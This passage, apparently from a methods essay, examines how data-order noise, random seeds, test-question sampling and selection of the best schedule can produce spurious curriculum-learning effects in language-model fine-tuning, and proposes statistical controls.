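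Sweeney tested the prediction on Pythia-1B, a small language model, by replaying the same 16 training steps in different orders from one saved state. The variance between orders was predicted to grow with the square of the learning rate for momentum and AdamW, and with its fourth power for plain gradient descent. The measured exponents were 2.00 for momentum, 1.83 for AdamW and 4.00 for plain gradient descent.

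The theory describes only short stretches of training in which the gradients barely change. The last batches of a stretch haven't yet had their full weight in the updates, but in a longer run, later steps supply most of the rest. The momentum formula alone would therefore leave only the last few dozen batches of the whole run underweighted. Changing gradients and AdamW's average of squared gradients can increase the effect of order, but the formula doesn't cover them.

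Sweeney also estimates how these effects add up over many stretches. With fresh shuffles they partly cancel, so 100 stretches have about 10 times the effect of one. With a sorted curriculum they can all go in the same direction, giving up to 100 times the effect. Sorting could therefore matter much more than the choice of shuffle, but the calculation doesn't show whether it would help or hurt.

### How often one shuffle gives the wrong answer

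In a more practical test, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps with AdamW on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one 50:50 and the other 70:30. Each mixture had 25 shuffles. The measure was held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training. The number of shuffles needed per mixture follows from a standard formula:

n ≥ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between shuffles, and Δ is the true gap between the mixtures. This many shuffles give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. The "reversed" column shows how often a pair of runs, one from each mixture, ranked the mixtures in the opposite order from the average result.

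| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation between shuffles | Reversed | Shuffles needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, a researcher who ran each mixture once would have picked the wrong one a third of the time. Even 25 shuffles don't establish which mixture is better at that rate. The standard error of the gap is 0.00168 × √(2/25) = 0.00048, which puts the gap only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. The figure of 65 shuffles is therefore rough too.

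The gaps are also tiny, and the experiment compares two mixtures rather than comparing a curriculum with random order. It shows that variation from data order can obscure a small difference, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a typical fine-tuning run gains or loses from its shuffle.

### What repeated fine-tuning runs show

Studies of accuracy have found much larger variation, though most change other things besides the data order. In the classic study, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four classification tasks, changing only the data order and the random starting values of the small final layer. On the three smaller tasks they tried every combination of 25 orders and 25 sets of starting values, and the two contributed about equally to the variation.

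The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 sentence pairs, but only 0.28 points on SST, which has 67,000 examples. Part of the variation on RTE came from failed runs that did little better than always giving the most common answer.

Newer studies have found similar variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 over five seeds on RTE, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with new seeds, which changed both the shuffle and the starting values of the added matrices, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the scoring program needed, compared with 10% and 3% in the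 others.

That spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training method. They estimated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are very uncertain because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Their 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

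Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't always measure order noise. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the three seeds changed the starting values but not the data order, because the training program never passed the seed to the shuffling step. The reported spread therefore excludes order noise.

Software can also produce what looks like a curriculum effect. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) tested unusual training schedules on very small language models. One apparent curriculum effect, of about 0.04 to 0.11 bits per byte of text, disappeared on a different computing platform, and the paper suggests the most likely cause was how a compiler had optimised the program. Two other schedules seemed to improve the loss by 0.023 and 0.021, but both gains were smaller than the 0.041 range across 30 ordinary runs with different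 seeds.

### Error from the test questions

A score also depends on which questions are in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the resulting standard error using the same formula as for pass rates, but with independent questions in place of repeated answers. For 60% accuracy on 512 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/512), or about 2.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the errors are independent, so a gain has to reach about 6 points to be significant. Jia and colleagues used 512 questions per test set, so most of the 3- to 6-point gains they highlight would be weak evidence on their own.

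A paired comparison can be more precise when both models answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only those where the models differ. Suppose that, out of 512 questions, model A alone gets 60 right and model B alone gets 40 right. Model A leads by 20 questions, or 3.9 points. The standard error is √(100 − 20²/512)/512, or 1.9 points, so the lead is just significant. If the models instead differed on 200 questions, split 110 to 90, the lead would be the same but its standard error would be 2.8 points.

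The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Several questions about the same passage, or several versions of one problem, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error in test scores: the choice of questions, and variation in a model's answers to the same question. Comparing two models question by question reduces the first, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the second. Using both methods can reveal differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can. Error from varying answers is large on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), sampling new answers from the same models moved scores on the 30 problems of AIME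 2024 by up to 15 points.

Finding the largest source of error first can avoid unnecessary training runs. Chen and colleagues estimated that 86% of the variance between seeds in their mathematics experiments came from sampling only four answers to each problem. Sampling more answers would have reduced that error with much less compute than more training. But in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, training noise was about twice as large as the error from the test questions.

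Even a perfect test measures only the two models that the researchers happened to train. In the example with 60 and 40 questions, if each model's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the lead rises from 1.9 to √(1.9² + 2 × 1.5²), or 2.8 points. A lead of 3.9 points is then no longer significant evidence of a difference between the training methods.

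### Picking the best of many schedules

Suppose twenty schedules are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that all twenty errors are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. This reaches 50% at x = 1.82, which is the median of the largest error, and the mean is 1.87. On average, the top-scoring schedule therefore looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average schedule, although it is no better.

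| Number of equally good schedules | Average lead of the best over the true average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 180 | 2.7 |

With the standard error of 2.2 points from the earlier example, the best of twenty would appear to lead by about 4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because every model answers the same questions, the lead shrinks to about 2.9 points. Jia and colleagues compared 20 sorted runs per model with one shuffled run, so we should expect leads of this size even if order makes no difference. Llama's gain of 8.4 points on GSM8K is about twice as large, so test error and selection probably don't explain all of it. Training noise as large as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found could still explain the rest.

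Testing many schedules is likely to produce a false positive unless the significance tests allow for the number of comparisons. If a researcher runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level and no schedule has any effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by fitting one statistical model to all the results instead of testing each pair separately.

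Dodge and colleagues showed how much scores can rise just from picking the best run. Their best BERT run on RTE scored 77.3, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model and training method. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, their best run beat the published score of XLNet, a newer model. Evaluating each run more often during training raised the best score further, because each checkpoint evaluated is another chance to pick a lucky result.

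Selection also affects their evidence that some data orders are better than others. On the three smaller tasks, they compared the best of 25 orders with the worst and got p-values between 0.003 and 0.011. But even if all 25 orders were equally good, the best and worst averages would typically be about 3.9 standard errors apart, and an ordinary test that ignores the selection would give a p-value just under 0.01. Those results are therefore close to what chance would produce. Their result on SST is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.000013.

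Chen and colleagues tested whether the better of two training orders would stay better when they repeated the experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six pairs of mathematical topics in both orders, with three seeds for each. The largest difference was for algebra and combinatorics, where starting with combinatorics raised the summed accuracy on the two topics by 6.2 points. When they repeated the whole comparison twice, starting with combinatorics lowered the summed accuracy by 1.0 point in the first repeat and raised it by 1.5 points in the second. The better order also changed for one other pair when they repeated the comparison.

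The pair with the largest difference was also the noisiest, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points between repetitions, against a median of 0.8 for the other five pairs. Researchers who look for the largest effect tend to select noisy conditions like this one, so judging the selected condition by the average noise across all conditions overstates its reliability. These experiments ordered topics rather than difficulty levels, but the same problem arises whenever researchers choose a curriculum by its score.

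### Controls that isolate the effect of order

Five controls help to separate a real effect of order from these other causes.

- **Several shuffles.** If a curriculum is no different from a typical shuffle, it still has a 50% chance of beating one random-order run and a 25% chance of beating all of three. It takes 19 shuffles to bring the chance of beating them all down to 5%. The seed must change the data order as well as the starting values, and a curriculum that leaves some choices to chance needs several runs too.
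- **A random curriculum.** Wu and colleagues used this control with image classifiers. If it does as well as the real curriculum, the difficulty score isn't responsible for the gain.
- **Equal tuning.** Random order needs as much tuning as the curriculum. Otherwise a curriculum can appear to win, as in the early results of Weber and colleagues at a low learning rate.
- **Matched exposure.** Both conditions need the same mixture of examples. Chen and colleagues first compared topic orders using 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems, so changing the order also changed the length of the last stage. When they used 622 of each, the ranking of the orders reversed.
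- **A schedule fixed in advance.** Researchers can use pilot runs to choose the difficulty score, direction and pace, then test that one schedule with new shuffles and questions that played no part in the choice. They also need to fix the length of training and the rule for picking a checkpoint. In Chen and colleagues' longest-studied pair, algebra and combinatorics, the better order changed at least twice within a single run.

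Choosing one schedule in advance also makes it practical to run the other controls. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs per condition. Testing twenty schedules would take 180 runs, not counting baselines. Testing one schedule against random order, a random curriculum and the same mixture in shuffled order would take 36.
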